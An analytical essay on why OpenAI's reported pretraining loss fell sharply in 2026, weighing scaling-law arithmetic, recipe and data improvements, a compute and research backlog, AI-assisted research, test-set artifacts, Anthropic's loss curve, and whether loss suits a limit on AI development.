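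The factor of seven is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten, according to a Swedish summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Thirteen models are few for fitting a line with a bend in it, and the decline before the bend was uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as METR's first line falls over its whole length, and then stayed flat for almost three years. A graph that started at GPT-4 would show an even sharper break in 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 shows that OpenAI's loss had dropped quickly before.

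### Why a steady fall gets more expensive

A standard scaling law would have suggested that progress should slow down. In the formula

L = E + aC^(−b)

more compute reduces only the part of the loss above the floor E. To bring the loss from L₁ down to L₂, a developer has to multiply training compute by

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/b)

As the loss gets closer to the floor, a reduction of the same size removes a larger share of the remaining gap, so it takes a larger multiple of compute. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year.

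OpenAI has not published E or b for its codebase, so the table uses b = 0.18 from the corrected DeepMind formula for general text, GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 as the starting point, and three possible floors. Each entry is the factor by which compute would have to grow in that year.

| Assumed floor | A fall of 0.022 in a year | A fall of 0.156 in a year | Another 0.156 the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
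| 0 | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 20 | 950 |

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year. That would be just enough if the floor were zero, but then a good enough model could predict every token of OpenAI's code with certainty. Any realistic floor would require faster growth. The comparison is loose, because the spending covers everything OpenAI uses compute for, a dollar buys more operations each year, and b may be higher for code than for general text. Still, either OpenAI increased the compute in its pretraining runs much faster than its spending, or it got more out of each operation.

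### A better recipe

Epoch AI uses "algorithmic progress" for innovations that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and it has estimated the rate in pretraining from the losses of 231 language models (Epoch AI). The same progress shows up as a lower loss at equal compute. One can put it into the scaling law with a multiplier k:

L = E + a(kC)^(−b)

A recipe with k = 2 needs half as much compute as the old recipe to reach the same loss. In the table's last row, lowering the loss by 0.156 requires a 20-fold increase in compute multiplied by k. If compute tripled, k would have to be nearly 7.

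Better training data can have the same effect as a better algorithm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times the compute. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or slightly less than a doubling every year. A sevenfold improvement in recipes in one year would be far outside that pattern.

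Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer from it about OpenAI. First, Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison when the training data differ. Second, 10^19 FLOP is about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Some improvements do little in small models but a lot in large ones, so a small experiment would miss most of their benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which using a mixture-of-experts design is equivalent to having 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times the compute at 10^25 FLOP.

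This is not evidence that scaling laws failed in 2026. A developer fits a scaling law to one recipe, and the fitted constants contain no information about untried recipes. After settling on a new recipe, OpenAI could have trained a few small models with it and forecast the large model's loss, as it did for GPT-4. Nothing in the published figures suggests that such forecasts went wrong. The people who were surprised had extrapolated the trend in loss over time, which depended on how much compute OpenAI would put into pretraining and how quickly its recipes would improve, neither of which a scaling law predicts.

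### What changed at OpenAI

A forum user, gw (2026), gives the simplest account in *gw's Shortform* and thinks that public information explains most of the jump. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, when METR's graph bends. OpenAI had also been acquiring chips throughout those two years, so once it solved its pretraining problems it could do several larger training runs in quick succession. gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is longer than the three or four months that outsiders usually estimate for the largest runs.

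gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that it is the hypothesis to beat and that METR was wrong to leave it out. That seems fair. The account needs no new kind of progress, and it explains the timing. It also combines a backlog of compute with a backlog of research, which would have different consequences for forecasters but look the same on a graph of loss against date.

Another possibility is that AI had begun to speed up the research itself. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence, judged this the main cause of faster progress at the company. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had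 several plausible interpretations.

Nostalgebraist suspects that the late arrival of reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's speedup. That can't explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, because OpenAI measured its models before any reinforcement learning.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a small view of who finds improvements in pretraining. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to 4o4-ai's summary of a METR analysis, they set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time by a factor of 31, and AI agents were responsible for four of the records. (The factor of 31 overstates the gain in k, because some entries make better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations.) So people were still finding most of the improvements in the contest when OpenAI's loss began to drop. Agents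 inside OpenAI may have been doing more, but Pachocki wrote in November that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he didn't think AI had already set one off.

### Is it the test text?

The break could also come from the text OpenAI used to measure the losses. OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Ord points out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which would make their loss on code fall faster than their loss on other text.

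*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a forum post by Ivanov from late November, offers the best available check. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on mixtures of web pages, code and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, so a model that predicted code well generally predicted the other text well too.

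This weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it. The correlation was less reliable for individual datasets than for the mixtures, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset from one company. The 19 models also include none of OpenAI's recent ones.

The tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is a poor explanation for the break because it happened in 2024, before the trend broke. If it made that year's improvement look smaller than it was, the earlier trend line is too flat and the true speedup is less than sevenfold.

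### Data that would settle it

Training compute for each of the 13 models would help most. Raschka wants to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If all the models fell on one curve, that would mean OpenAI had only used more compute. If the 2026 models fell below the curve through the older ones, that would mean the training recipe had improved, and the size of the gap would give k.

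OpenAI could measure k more directly by training small models with the 2023 recipe and the 2026 recipe with equal compute, and repeating the comparison at several scales to catch improvements that matter only in large models. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data on how much their gains depend on scale. Measuring the same models' losses on ordinary prose would answer Ord's point.

Cotra and Denain also call for more data, and when OpenAI's figures came out, Cotra said she hoped other companies would publish theirs. One of the explanations can be tested by waiting. A backlog runs out, so if gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas if AI is speeding up the research, the decline should continue or get steeper.

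### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its pretraining losses on December 4. METR added them to its analysis the next day and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This fits gw's account quite well. A company that had not paused had less to catch up on, and its curve bends less. But if Anthropic's curve really bends, a pause at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, and something that affected both companies, such as more chips or help from AI, must also have contributed.

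Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and even these need to be compared with care. A fall of 0.1 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's text would be a much greater change than a fall of 0.1 from OpenAI's 0.9.

### What the loss forecasts

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He thinks it would be a poor basis for a limit on AI development, a use Pachocki had proposed. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, as with GPT-4o and o3, and developers can change the loss by altering how they train a model or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss, however capable it is, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

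Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic's other concern is that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

Ivanov estimated how much ability grows when loss stays the same, by fitting

index score = α − β × loss + γ × release date

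to the 19 open models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The fit was good (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in the same period, so about half of their progress didn't depend on a better base model. OpenAI's record suggests a similar or somewhat higher rate. The 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, at nearly the same loss, come to almost 10 points a year.

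A sudden improvement in loss should then speed up the other half of progress, but so far it hasn't visibly done so. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's similar one shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example in long reasoning. Improvement of that kind can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat, as it did at OpenAI before 2026. If it then slowed just as the loss began to fall, the index could have kept rising at about the same rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes receive less review than its reports. The hypothesis requires one source of progress to have weakened just as another picked up, which is a convenient coincidence. However, a company that moves people and chips from one kind of training to another might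 well produce it.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model would typically give the correct token a probability of about one half. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the 2026 rate, or in about three years at the earlier rate. Pachocki doesn't name any particular ability in the forecast. When OpenAI published the chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.
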